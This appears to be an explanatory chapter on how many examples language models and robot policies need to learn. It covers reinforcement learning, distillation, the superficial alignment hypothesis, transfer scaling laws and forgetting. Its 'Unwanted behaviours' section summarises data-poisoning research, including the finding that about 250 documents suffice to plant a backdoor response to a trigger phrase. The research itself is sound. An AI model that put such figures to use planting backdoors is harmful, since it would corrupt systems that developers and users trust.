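Whether reinforcement learning produces a new behaviour depends on how many groups of attempts contain a success, according to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This is about 8% when $p$ is 1% but less than 0.1% when $p$ is 0.01%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two problems on which the model almost never earned a reward gave the smallest gains, 18 and 9 points.

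A stronger model can provide more feedback on the same problem. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solutions, and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given each word. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) finds that distillation on one problem produces more than twice the gain of reinforcement learning on it. According to the account in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), distillation on one problem gave an accuracy of 68.5% after 300 steps, compared with 69.8% for 17,000 problems. The student's attempts at that one problem passed through 71.5% of the kinds of intermediate state that the researchers distinguished, so it got much of the feedback that the full dataset would have provided.

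### New facts

A model has to learn unrelated facts, like word meanings, one by one. A date within the last hundred years takes about 15 bits to specify, so 10,000 birthdays take about 150,000 bits. However capable the model is, it needs at least one example per birthday, and usually several.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in 2024 that language models learn fine-tuning examples containing new facts more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts about new individuals learned them slowly, while its performance on the individuals from pretraining dropped rapidly. Replaying old facts only partly solved this problem. The model also became overconfident in wrong answers as soon as it began to learn facts.

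Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously avoid this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking could acquire knowledge it lacked about how to set up a physics problem before doing the algebra. Given eight attempts at each of 160 hard problems, the model had solved at most 16 of them even once. In one condition, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the share of successful attempts at them from 10% to 28%.

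The higher score may reflect new knowledge, but it could also come from finishing within the length limit more often or making fewer slips. The experiment couldn't establish whether the supplied knowledge helped. The 28% is also for the training problems themselves and doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on just 1,000 prompts and responses (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). LIMO extends the idea to reasoning.

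Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the superficial alignment hypothesis to predict that a few examples would bring a model close to its best performance. They criticised the hypothesis because they found that models keep improving on many tasks with much more training.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from a missing definition. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

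$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the corresponding length when the program can also use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably have to be very long, because it must contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and calculate. With access to a language model, it may need only a short prompt. The hypothesis is that for many complex tasks, a short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

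In the experiments, the program is a Python script containing the prompt, training examples or LoRA adapter weights used to adapt the model. The researchers count the script and this material but not the standard software libraries. They compress the training examples using the model's predictions, as Alice did with her labels. This measure includes everything added to the model, whereas excess description length includes only what the model absorbs from its examples. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on the shortest length.

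| Model | Task | Before | Length | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | at most 29.6% | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | English to French | 22.6 BLEU | 3,992 bits | 34.4 BLEU |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The shortest program in the table is about 500 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

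The program length needed depends on the target performance, because early gains can take few bits and later ones far more. The 32-billion-parameter model reaches 72.2% with a few thousand bits, but the next six percentage points take about 275 times as many, and even the longest programs barely improve on that score.

This resolves the contradiction but leaves the hypothesis somewhat imprecise, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program must be to count as superficial. They therefore report the whole trade-off. It would be strange to call the longest programs superficial. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on school mathematics until the program reached about 50 billion bits, which is about the size of the model itself.

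They also couldn't measure how long the program would be without a pretrained model, though the hypothesis assumes it would be long. Their closest test used an Olmo3 7B network with random weights, which never scored above 1.1% on school mathematics, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. That shows how much their methods depend on pretraining, but not how long a program written from scratch would have to be.

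Later training by the models' developers greatly shortens the programs. For the versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B that had this training, making the programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. But the training had included examples from the school mathematics and instruction-following tasks, which may explain part of the effect.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA or a longer prompt

The shortest programs in those experiments were prompts, and the longest contained LoRA adapters. When there are only a few dozen examples, putting them in the prompt is a serious alternative to training. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

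| Method | New skills | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | best at labelling words with 64 examples, poor at planning | unchanged |
| LoRA | too few examples at 16, much better from 64 | stable with 64 examples, much worse from 512 |
| Full fine-tuning | works with as few as 16 examples | falls to zero with 64 examples |

"Labelling words" covers tasks such as marking each word as a noun or a verb. With 128 examples, both kinds of training did almost as well as the prompt on these tasks. Both did much better than the prompt at planning, such as working out how to rearrange a stack of blocks. The last column is based on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

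The zero for full fine-tuning probably overstates how much the model forgot. When Bohnet and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model other tasks, it labelled the words of the instructions instead of following them, so it may still have known many of the answers. The learning rate was also 10 to 100 times as high as the one Sun and colleagues used for their 32-billion-parameter model. At the lowest rate, severe forgetting disappeared, but the model didn't learn the new task properly. Bohnet and colleagues didn't use replay and chose not to stop training early, and their learning curves for full fine-tuning come from single runs. The comparison is therefore a good reason to be wary of default settings, but it shows little about what careful fine-tuning can do.

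A worked example in the prompt can also produce much of the improvement that reinforcement learning does. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem. The choice of example matters a lot, though, because the first of Qwen's official examples raised the score only to 54.0%. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause lasting forgetting, but the model has to process the examples again with every question.

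### The same count with different results

The number of examples a model needs depends on the kind of behaviour, the starting score and the target score. Gemma labelled 83.5% of words with the right part of speech after seeing one example in its prompt. Identifying which word in the sentence each word depends on is also a grammatical task, but Gemma scored only 9.6% on it with 128 examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning on 1,024 examples raised the score to about 20%, although the model had learned the training examples perfectly.

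The starting score matters just as much. Training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 by 37 points. It raised the score of the version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions by only 1.2 points, because that version started at 73.4%. Saying that one problem is enough to reach about 74% would be correct for both models, but it would hide the fact that the second was almost there before this training.

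For the target score, the best illustration is the exam used by Sun and colleagues, split by difficulty:

| AIME24 questions | No examples | 1,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 71.9% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 10 medium | 13.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| 12 hard | 1.0% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| 4 hardest | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The questions were sorted partly by how well similar fine-tuned models had done on them, so some of the contrast between medium and hard questions comes from the sorting itself. Another plausible reason is that hard questions have more steps. A model that gets each of six steps right 90% of the time completes all six only 53% of the time, compared with 74% if it gets each step right 95% of the time. A thousand examples may be enough to teach the model to attempt such a solution, but making each step more reliable takes many more.

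This model needs between 500 and 1,000 examples to score 50% on the whole exam, and between 5,000 and 10,000 to score 65%. It did not reach 70% with any number of examples that Sun and colleagues tried.

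## Why stronger models may need fewer examples

The number of examples needed to learn a behaviour also depends on the model. In the experiments with zero, the pretrained network needed about half as many examples as an identical network without pretraining. If this holds generally, a developer with a stronger model will need less new data.

"Stronger" can mean that a model has more pretraining data, more parameters, or a higher starting score on the probe. These usually go together, as they did when RoBERTa outperformed ESIM on the word-meaning probes.

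A model with a higher starting score needs fewer examples partly because it has less left to gain. The more interesting question is whether models that start higher also learn faster.

### Three possible explanations

Suppose a strong model learns a rule from 30 examples and a weaker one needs 300. The stronger model may already have the features the rule depends on, which are properties of the input that its activations represent, such as whether a sentence contains a past-tense verb. A model without those features has to learn them from the new examples. If this explains the difference, the weaker model should need more examples even when every example is clear, and the stronger model's advantage should disappear once both have the features.

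Alternatively, both models may have the feature, but only the stronger one tends to use it. A small dataset usually fits several rules, as Naik and colleagues' numerical pairs did, and the model learns one of them. If this explanation is right, the two models should do equally well when the examples fit only the intended rule, and differ only when the examples also fit a shortcut.

Finally, a larger network might learn more from each example. If so, larger models should learn everything faster, including arbitrary associations that pretraining does not prepare them for, and they should do so even without pretraining.

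### Having a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated the first two explanations with training sets that fit two rules equally well. Here is a simplified example:

| Used for | Sentence | Irregular past verb? | Title case? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The Cats Slept | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | The cats meow | no | no | 0 |
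| Testing | The cats slept | yes | no | 1 |
| Testing | The Cats Meow | no | yes | 0 |

A model can get every training sentence right by using either the verb or the capitals. Using the verb also gets both test sentences right, while using the capitals gets both wrong.

The researchers made 20 such tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. Besides irregular verbs, the linguistic features include whether the sentence has an adjective and whether its main verb ends in "-ing". The surface features include title case, sentence length and whether the word "the" occurs. The test sentences use different templates and different irregular verbs from the training sentences, so memorising doesn't help.

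The linguistic bias score summarises the result as the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the correct labels on the test sentences. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 that it always follows the surface rule, and 0 that it favours neither. If both labels are equally common and the model is equally accurate on each, the score is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is its accuracy, so an accuracy of 90% gives a score of 0.8.

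Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 in a set of 10,000) with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. This is a variant of inoculation in which nearly all the training data still supports the shortcut.

They pretrained three RoBERTa models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. As a control, they first fine-tuned every model on unambiguous versions of the tasks. Most models did almost perfectly on most features. The clear exceptions were adjectives and the distinction between constructions like "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep", on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly. For the other features, even a million words of pretraining was enough.

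The preference for those features came much later. The table shows how many clarifying sentences models needed before they began to favour the linguistic rule, across all 20 tasks combined.

| Pretraining words | Clarifying sentences per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch is incomplete even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | the switch has partly happened with none |

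For these tasks, then, much of the benefit of additional pretraining came from making the models more likely to use features they already had. McCoy and colleagues had suspected something similar of BERT, which seemed to have the grammatical information it needed but not use it.

The largest contrast Warstadt and colleagues describe is for irregular verbs and title case, the pair in the example above. RoBERTa-base reliably followed the verb rule with 10 clarifying sentences in 10,000, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words never followed the verb rule, although they eventually stopped following the title-case rule.

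This tenfold difference is approximate, because the experiment tested only three amounts. The weaker models may have needed between 31 and 100 sentences, and RoBERTa-base between 1 and 10. The pair is also a hard one, because the models strongly favoured title case. They only weakly favoured sentence length, and most followed the linguistic rule instead without any clarifying sentences.

RoBERTa-base also differs from the others in more than the amount of text. The smaller sets contained only Wikipedia articles and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base had also read news and web pages. Those are full of headlines in title case, so perhaps it had learned that capitals reveal little about grammar. It is a single model, too, where each of the other amounts has three. The cleanest comparison is between the models with 10 million and 1 billion words, which all have 125 million parameters and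 the same kinds of text. The trend holds there as well, but it is less dramatic. (The 1-million-word models are smaller, at 45 million parameters.)

I would hesitate to draw a sharp line between having a feature and preferring it, though.

The control tasks supplied thousands of unambiguous examples, so a model could pass them even if it represented the feature only weakly. If the capitals are much easier to detect than the verb, a fine-tuned model will probably rely on the capitals. More pretraining may therefore have strengthened the verb feature without teaching the model anything about which features matter.

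### What a larger model is worth in data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained transformers with many different parameter counts on the same English text, then fine-tuned them on different amounts of Python code. They also trained transformers of the same sizes on Python alone.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" measures the benefit of pretraining as effective data transferred, which is the additional Python that a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. This is the horizontal distance between the learning curves with and without pretraining. In one example with 300,000 characters of Python for fine-tuning, pretraining was equivalent to about a thousand times that amount of additional data.

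When new data is scarce, a simple formula fits the results:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

$D_T$ is the effective data transferred and $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters. For English to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, roughly half of what the researchers measured in their example, so it is only approximate. With ten times as many parameters, $D_T$ rises by a factor of $10^{0.38}$, or 2.4, to about 340 million. To get the same increase from the smaller model, we would have to raise $D_F^{0.18}$ by a factor of 2.4, which takes

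$$10^{0.38/0.18} \approx 130$$

times as much Python, or 39 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues round this to a hundredfold.

The exchange rate is so high mainly because adding Python fine-tuning data increases transfer only slightly. Doubling that data raises $D_T$ by 13%. When half the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 9,000. With that much more Python, the fine-tuning data would exceed the transferred data, and the formula would no longer apply.

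The comparison between sizes also assumes that large and small models do about equally well without pretraining. Otherwise, equal effective data would not mean equal performance, because $D_T$ is measured against a model of the same size trained from scratch. The assumption roughly holds when data is scarce. Models trained only on a small, fixed amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept getting better.

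Without pretraining, the extra parameters did not help once the data ran short, which is evidence that size alone does not let a network get more out of each example. Larger models seem to need less Python because they learn more that is useful for Python from their English pretraining.

Pretraining can also hurt performance. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining, and the pretrained ones didn't catch up even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would fix it, though they had taken their settings from training on English and tuned them little for fine-tuning.

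### What later measurements change

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. Their formula also multiplies the two effects:

$$L = A\,X^{-\alpha}\,D_F^{-\beta} + E.$$

$L$ is the loss after fine-tuning, $X$ is either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, and $E$ is the loss that remains however much of either is added. The constants differ from those of Hernandez and colleagues. A model $c$ times as large needs $c^{\alpha/\beta}$ times less new data for the same loss, so model size can still be exchanged for new data, though the rate varied a great deal between tasks.

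On this account, a larger model has a head start over a smaller one, but doubling the new data removes the same share of the avoidable loss from both, because the exponent $\beta$ is the same for every model size.

Increasing model size usually helped more than increasing pretraining data. The comparison may slightly favour size, because the researchers measured the effect of pretraining data using unfinished versions of one model instead of models that had completed a shorter pretraining. Their smallest fine-tuning set had 8,000 examples, so applying the formula to a hundred examples is a guess.

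More pretraining also has diminishing returns. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 versions of one 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fitted

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the number of pretraining steps and $f$ the amount of new data. The constant $G$, the transfer gap, is what remains in the brackets however long pretraining lasts. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for invented biographies from a fictional universe.

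The fitted values for the biographies imply that the benefit of further pretraining fades quickly. Doubling pretraining from 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) to 2,000 would cut the new data needed to about a quarter. Doubling it from 143,000 steps (300 billion tokens), where this model's pretraining ended, would reduce the new data needed by only about 6%. Most of the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested had seen less than 2 billion tokens. That would put them on the steep part of such a curve, which may be why pretraining made so much difference to them.

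The content of the pretraining data matters as well as its amount. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studies, in a physics setting, how the data's diversity and similarity to the later task change the scaling-law exponents.

There is some evidence that larger models learn more general rules from the same examples. In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) trained models with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters on one grammatical pattern at a time and tested them on many others. For example, "anything" is acceptable in both "John did not see anything" and "If John sees anything, he will be surprised". A model can learn these as two separate facts or as one rule about where "anything" may occur.

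The larger models applied more of what they learned about one pattern to related patterns, and a model that learns one rule instead of two facts should need fewer examples. But the larger models also predicted new text better, which shows that they had learned more from the same pretraining text. They may therefore have generalised better because they had better features, rather than simply because they were larger.

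### Whether a higher starting score predicts faster learning

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. The model needed a few dozen examples to reach human accuracy on some tasks and thousands on others. Tasks with similar zero-shot accuracy often needed very different numbers of examples.

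They rescaled the learning curve so that zero-shot accuracy counts as 0 and the best attainable accuracy as 1, then measured the area under it. Rescaling removes the advantage a model gets simply from starting higher, so the area reflects how quickly the model closes the remaining gap. Zero-shot accuracy was a poor predictor of that speed.

A better guide to how much data a task needs was whether its examples change the model's weights in similar ways. For each of 32 examples the model was unsure about, Je and Raffel computed the weight change that would improve its answer, then measured how similar these changes were. When the changes were similar, learning one example also helped with the others, and the task tended to need less data (rank correlation 0.675).

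These results compare different tasks on one model, so they don't rule out that, on a single task, a model with a higher starting score learns faster. Testing this requires several models on the same task, and some of the best recent data comes from robots.

### Robot demonstrations

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers pretrain it on data from many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the task they care about. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compared six such models in simulation. The table shows success rates for two models from the π family and three from Nvidia's GR00T family. Each set contains ten tasks, so 25 demonstrations is two or three per task.

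| Model | Spatial, 25 demonstrations | Object, 25 | Goal, 25 | Spatial, all 432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 35.8% | 12.0% | 21.5% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 46.5% | 35.8% | 98.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 97.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 8.0% | 19.8% | 97.2% |

π0.5 needed 2 to 5 times fewer demonstrations than its predecessor, π0. The two have the same architecture and differ mainly in pretraining, so size isn't the reason. On a fourth set, with longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations, while π0 reached only 49.8% after 100. With all the demonstrations of the Spatial set, the difference vanished.

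The GR00T models are an exception to this rule. Nvidia reports better zero-shot performance for each new version, and the newer versions have more pretraining data and larger networks for producing movements. N1.6 and N1.7 are therefore stronger than N1.5 in all three senses and should have needed fewer demonstrations. But they needed more on three of the four sets and were slightly ahead only on the longer tasks.

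Chand and Villa Floran drew only one sample of demonstrations for each amount, and they used the same learning rate for all the GR00T models, which may have suited N1.5 best. Nvidia's zero-shot results also come from different tests. Still, N1.5 was ahead at every amount tested on those three sets, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

In another of their experiments, they froze the part of π0.5 that processes images and language and trained only the part that produces movements. Its success with all the demonstrations fell from 97% to 74% on the Spatial set and from 98% to 47% on the longer tasks, so fine-tuning still had to adjust the features π0.5 had learned in pretraining. Freezing made little difference to the three GR00T models in the table, whose developers had largely kept that part frozen during pretraining too.

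Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared π0.5 with a model called ACT on a real, inexpensive robot arm. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. ACT had no pretraining on robots, although its image-processing part had learned from ordinary photographs. Each model made 40 attempts per amount of data:

| Demonstrations | π0.5 successes | ACT successes |
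|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 1 |
| 25 | 28 | 11 |
| 50 | 27 | 18 |
| 100 | 30 | 37 |
| 200 | 29 | 35 |

Pretraining gave a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations but no measurable advantage with 100 or more. One would expect this shrinking benefit from the text experiments. In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, ten times as much new data raises the transferred data $D_T$ only by a factor of 1.5, so $D_T$ becomes a much smaller multiple of the new data.

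It is less certain that ACT overtook π0.5. The gap at 100 demonstrations could be due to chance, and Cowling trained each model for a fixed number of steps regardless of the amount of data. This means π0.5 was trained on each demonstration about 17 times less often when there were 200 than when there were 12, and its success rate may have levelled off because it needed longer training. The fine-tuning method mattered even more than the amount of data. When fine-tuned using LoRA, with settings that turned out to be unsuitable, the same pretrained π0.5 succeeded in only 4 of 110 attempts.

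### Unwanted behaviours

If stronger models learn from fewer examples, they should also need fewer examples to learn behaviours their developers don't want. The evidence on this appears to conflict.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 showed an unwanted behaviour. Larger models generally learned more of this behaviour from the same training. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for two of the three behaviours tested, but it was reversed in the Gemma 2 family.

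Bowen and colleagues mention better sample efficiency as one possible reason. Another is that larger models' safety training may be easier to undo, which would have nothing to do with learning in general. Bowen and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour each model learned from a given number of examples, so their results don't show how many fewer examples a larger model needs.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found instead that larger models needed about as many examples as smaller ones. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding to the training data a small number of documents that taught an unwanted response to a particular phrase. At every size 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much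 ordinary text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of ordinary text, and it made little difference. This is some evidence against the explanation that larger models do learn from fewer examples, but the additional ordinary text they are trained on dilutes those examples and cancels the advantage. If dilution has little effect, it could cancel only a small advantage, although this test covered only a fourfold range.

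The experiment could also have missed a modest advantage. Since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, one model might have needed 240 and another 110. A large difference is unlikely, because the behaviour appeared at a similar point in training at every model size.

A more convincing explanation for the studies' different results is that they trained different kinds of behaviour. A response to an arbitrary phrase is unrelated to anything else a model reads, so the model's existing features and preferences can't help it learn the response faster. A larger model would need fewer examples only if it generally learned more from each one, and the near-constant number of examples across model sizes suggests that size helps little with this. Bowen and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining, and two of their three behaviours relied largely on things the models could already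 do. Training on those two was closer to elicitation, where a larger model's better pretraining could help.

The third behaviour was supposed to appear only under a particular condition, which makes it the most similar to the one Souly and colleagues taught. It is also the only one whose trend with size was not significant. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the trend was in the same direction as the others and was mostly significant when the Gemma 2 models were excluded.

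The training stage could still be responsible. Souly and colleagues repeated their test in fine-tuning, and the number of unwanted examples again mattered much more than the amount of ordinary data. But their detailed fine-tuning tests used a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would have needed fewer examples. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to fine-tune several sizes of the same pretrained model on the same arbitrary association and count the examples each one needs.

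## Whether stronger models forget less

Stronger models would be easier to teach new behaviours if they needed fewer examples and also lost less performance on the original task. BERT lost much less than ESIM on both the logic puzzles and the word-meaning probes, but those results don't show whether its size was the reason.

There are good reasons to expect larger models to forget less. A larger network has more room for new information, so it can learn without overwriting as much of the old. It may also use more distinct features for different tasks. If a network uses the same features to recognise cats and trucks, adjusting them to recognise trucks better can easily make it worse at recognising cats.

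But a stronger model can also lose more accuracy, because it starts further above chance. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing scores 50%, a model that starts at 90% can fall 40 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 55% can fall only five. Long pretraining may also leave the weights so finely adjusted that any given change harms performance more.

### Comparing models at the same new-task score

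Suppose a small model and a large one both learn the Dave puzzles, with these invented results:

| Weight updates | Small model: puzzles | Small model: points lost on original task | Large model: puzzles | Large model: points lost on original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 2 | 80% | 4 |
| 200 | 80% | 7 | 90% | 6 |

After 100 updates, the small model has lost half as many points as the large one, but it has also learned much less. By the time it reaches 80% on the puzzles, it has lost 7 points, while the large model lost only 4 to reach the same score. Which model forgets less therefore depends on whether they are compared after equal training or at an equal score.

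Developers usually need the second comparison, because a model that hasn't learned the task is no use to them, however well it remembers everything else. But this comparison doesn't account for the models' different starting accuracies. If the large model started at 70% on the puzzles and the small one at 50%, the large one had less to learn, so even if it forgot less, it might not forget less for the same amount of learning.

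### Evidence from image classifiers

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) compares networks over a range of new-task scores. Three were vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as BERT processes words, with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters. Five were ResNets, an older design, with 14 to 63 million. All had learned to sort about 14 million images into some 26,000 categories.

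Each network then learned to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The researchers tried several learning rates for the second task and measured accuracy on both tasks throughout. These measurements give a curve, which they call the forgetting frontier, that shows the best accuracy a network can keep on the first task at each level of accuracy on the second.

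The frontier improved with model size in both designs. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% on the first task while learning the second, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. More pretraining images and longer pretraining also helped. The trend also held for other images, including flowers, pets and house numbers.

Larger networks were also better at the first task to begin with, which could have explained the result. To rule this out, Ramasesh and colleagues cut short the first task's training for pretrained ResNets, so that they did no better on it than ResNets without pretraining. The pretrained ones still forgot much less. Among the ResNets without pretraining, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones, so size seems to have helped only in combination with pretraining. (The Python experiments in the previous section had a similar result for learning.)

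They also measured how much the networks' representations of different categories overlap. Let each row of $F_A$ hold a network's activations for one image of category A, and likewise for $F_B$. The overlap is

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\lVert F_A F_B^{\top} \rVert^2}{\lVert F_A F_A^{\top} \rVert \, \lVert F_B F_B^{\top} \rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the activations for the two categories point in completely unrelated directions and 1 if they are identical. For categories from different tasks, the average was 0.91 in a ResNet without pretraining and 0.47 in the same network with it. Among pretrained networks, it fell further as size increased. This fits the idea that separate representations protect old tasks, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the overlap while holding everything else fixed.

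These results are about a task that the networks learned after pretraining. They did much worse at keeping what they had learned in pretraining itself. The table shows accuracy on the original categories before and after the networks learned to read house numbers:

| Network | Parameters | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 0.0% | 37.9 |
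| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 0.3% | 44.3 |
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 0.9% | 26.3 |
| Largest transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 30.2% | 17.4 |

Both ResNets lost nearly all their accuracy, and the larger one lost more points only because it started with more. The largest transformer kept nearly two thirds of its accuracy, so size may have helped there. This test is more relevant to language models, since most of what developers want to preserve comes from pretraining.

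Ramasesh and colleagues ran only one test on language models. They trained models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then, for longer, on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy at predicting both kinds of text improved with model size. But larger models predict all kinds of text better anyway, and the researchers didn't repeat their control for the starting score, so the result is weak evidence about forgetting.

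### Why another study found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger language models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five writing tasks in a row, from simplifying text to writing headlines. After each task they calculated what percentage of its original score the model had lost on several tests, then averaged these losses over the five tasks. The last column below is calculated differently, as explained after the table.

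| Parameters | Knowledge, before and after | Average loss | Reading, before and after | Average loss | Share of reading score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27.6% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 26.8% | 66% |

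The knowledge questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25%, and every model ended close to that. The largest model lost the most accuracy because it started eight points above guessing, while the smallest started only two points above. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

The reading test is more informative because the models started further above chance. Its questions also have four choices, so chance is 25%, and the last column includes only the part of the score above that. By that measure, the largest model lost the least proportionally and the smallest model lost the most, which roughly reverses the trend. The largest model still had the highest score of the four on both tests at the end.

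A higher starting score doesn't always lead to a larger loss, however. LLaMA 7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on the knowledge test. Alpaca, the same model after fine-tuning on 52,000 varied instructions, started slightly higher and fell only to 29.9%.

The learning rate is another possible cause. Luo and colleagues used the same one for every size of BLOOMZ, and it may have suited some sizes better than others. Joshi and colleagues compared two combinations of learning rate and batch size when training Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The scores on the new task differed by about one point, but the average scores on the original tasks differed by more than nine. That is more than the difference between what the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models lost on either test in the table. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, so the larger model still needed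 careful settings.

Larger models might also forget more because they learn more. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, proposed this explanation after fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA. The experiments varied how many parameters LoRA added and how long training lasted. They measured forgetting on Wikipedia text as the fine-tuned model's loss when the correct answer is whatever the original model would have predicted. If $F$ is this loss and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the new data, the results lie close to a straight line:

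$$F = s - c\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

For a set of instructions, $c$ was 1.73, so forgetting rose by about 0.17 for each 0.1 drop in the loss on the new data. For recent news articles, $c$ was 1.06. The line explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97% for the news, mostly regardless of how many parameters LoRA trained.

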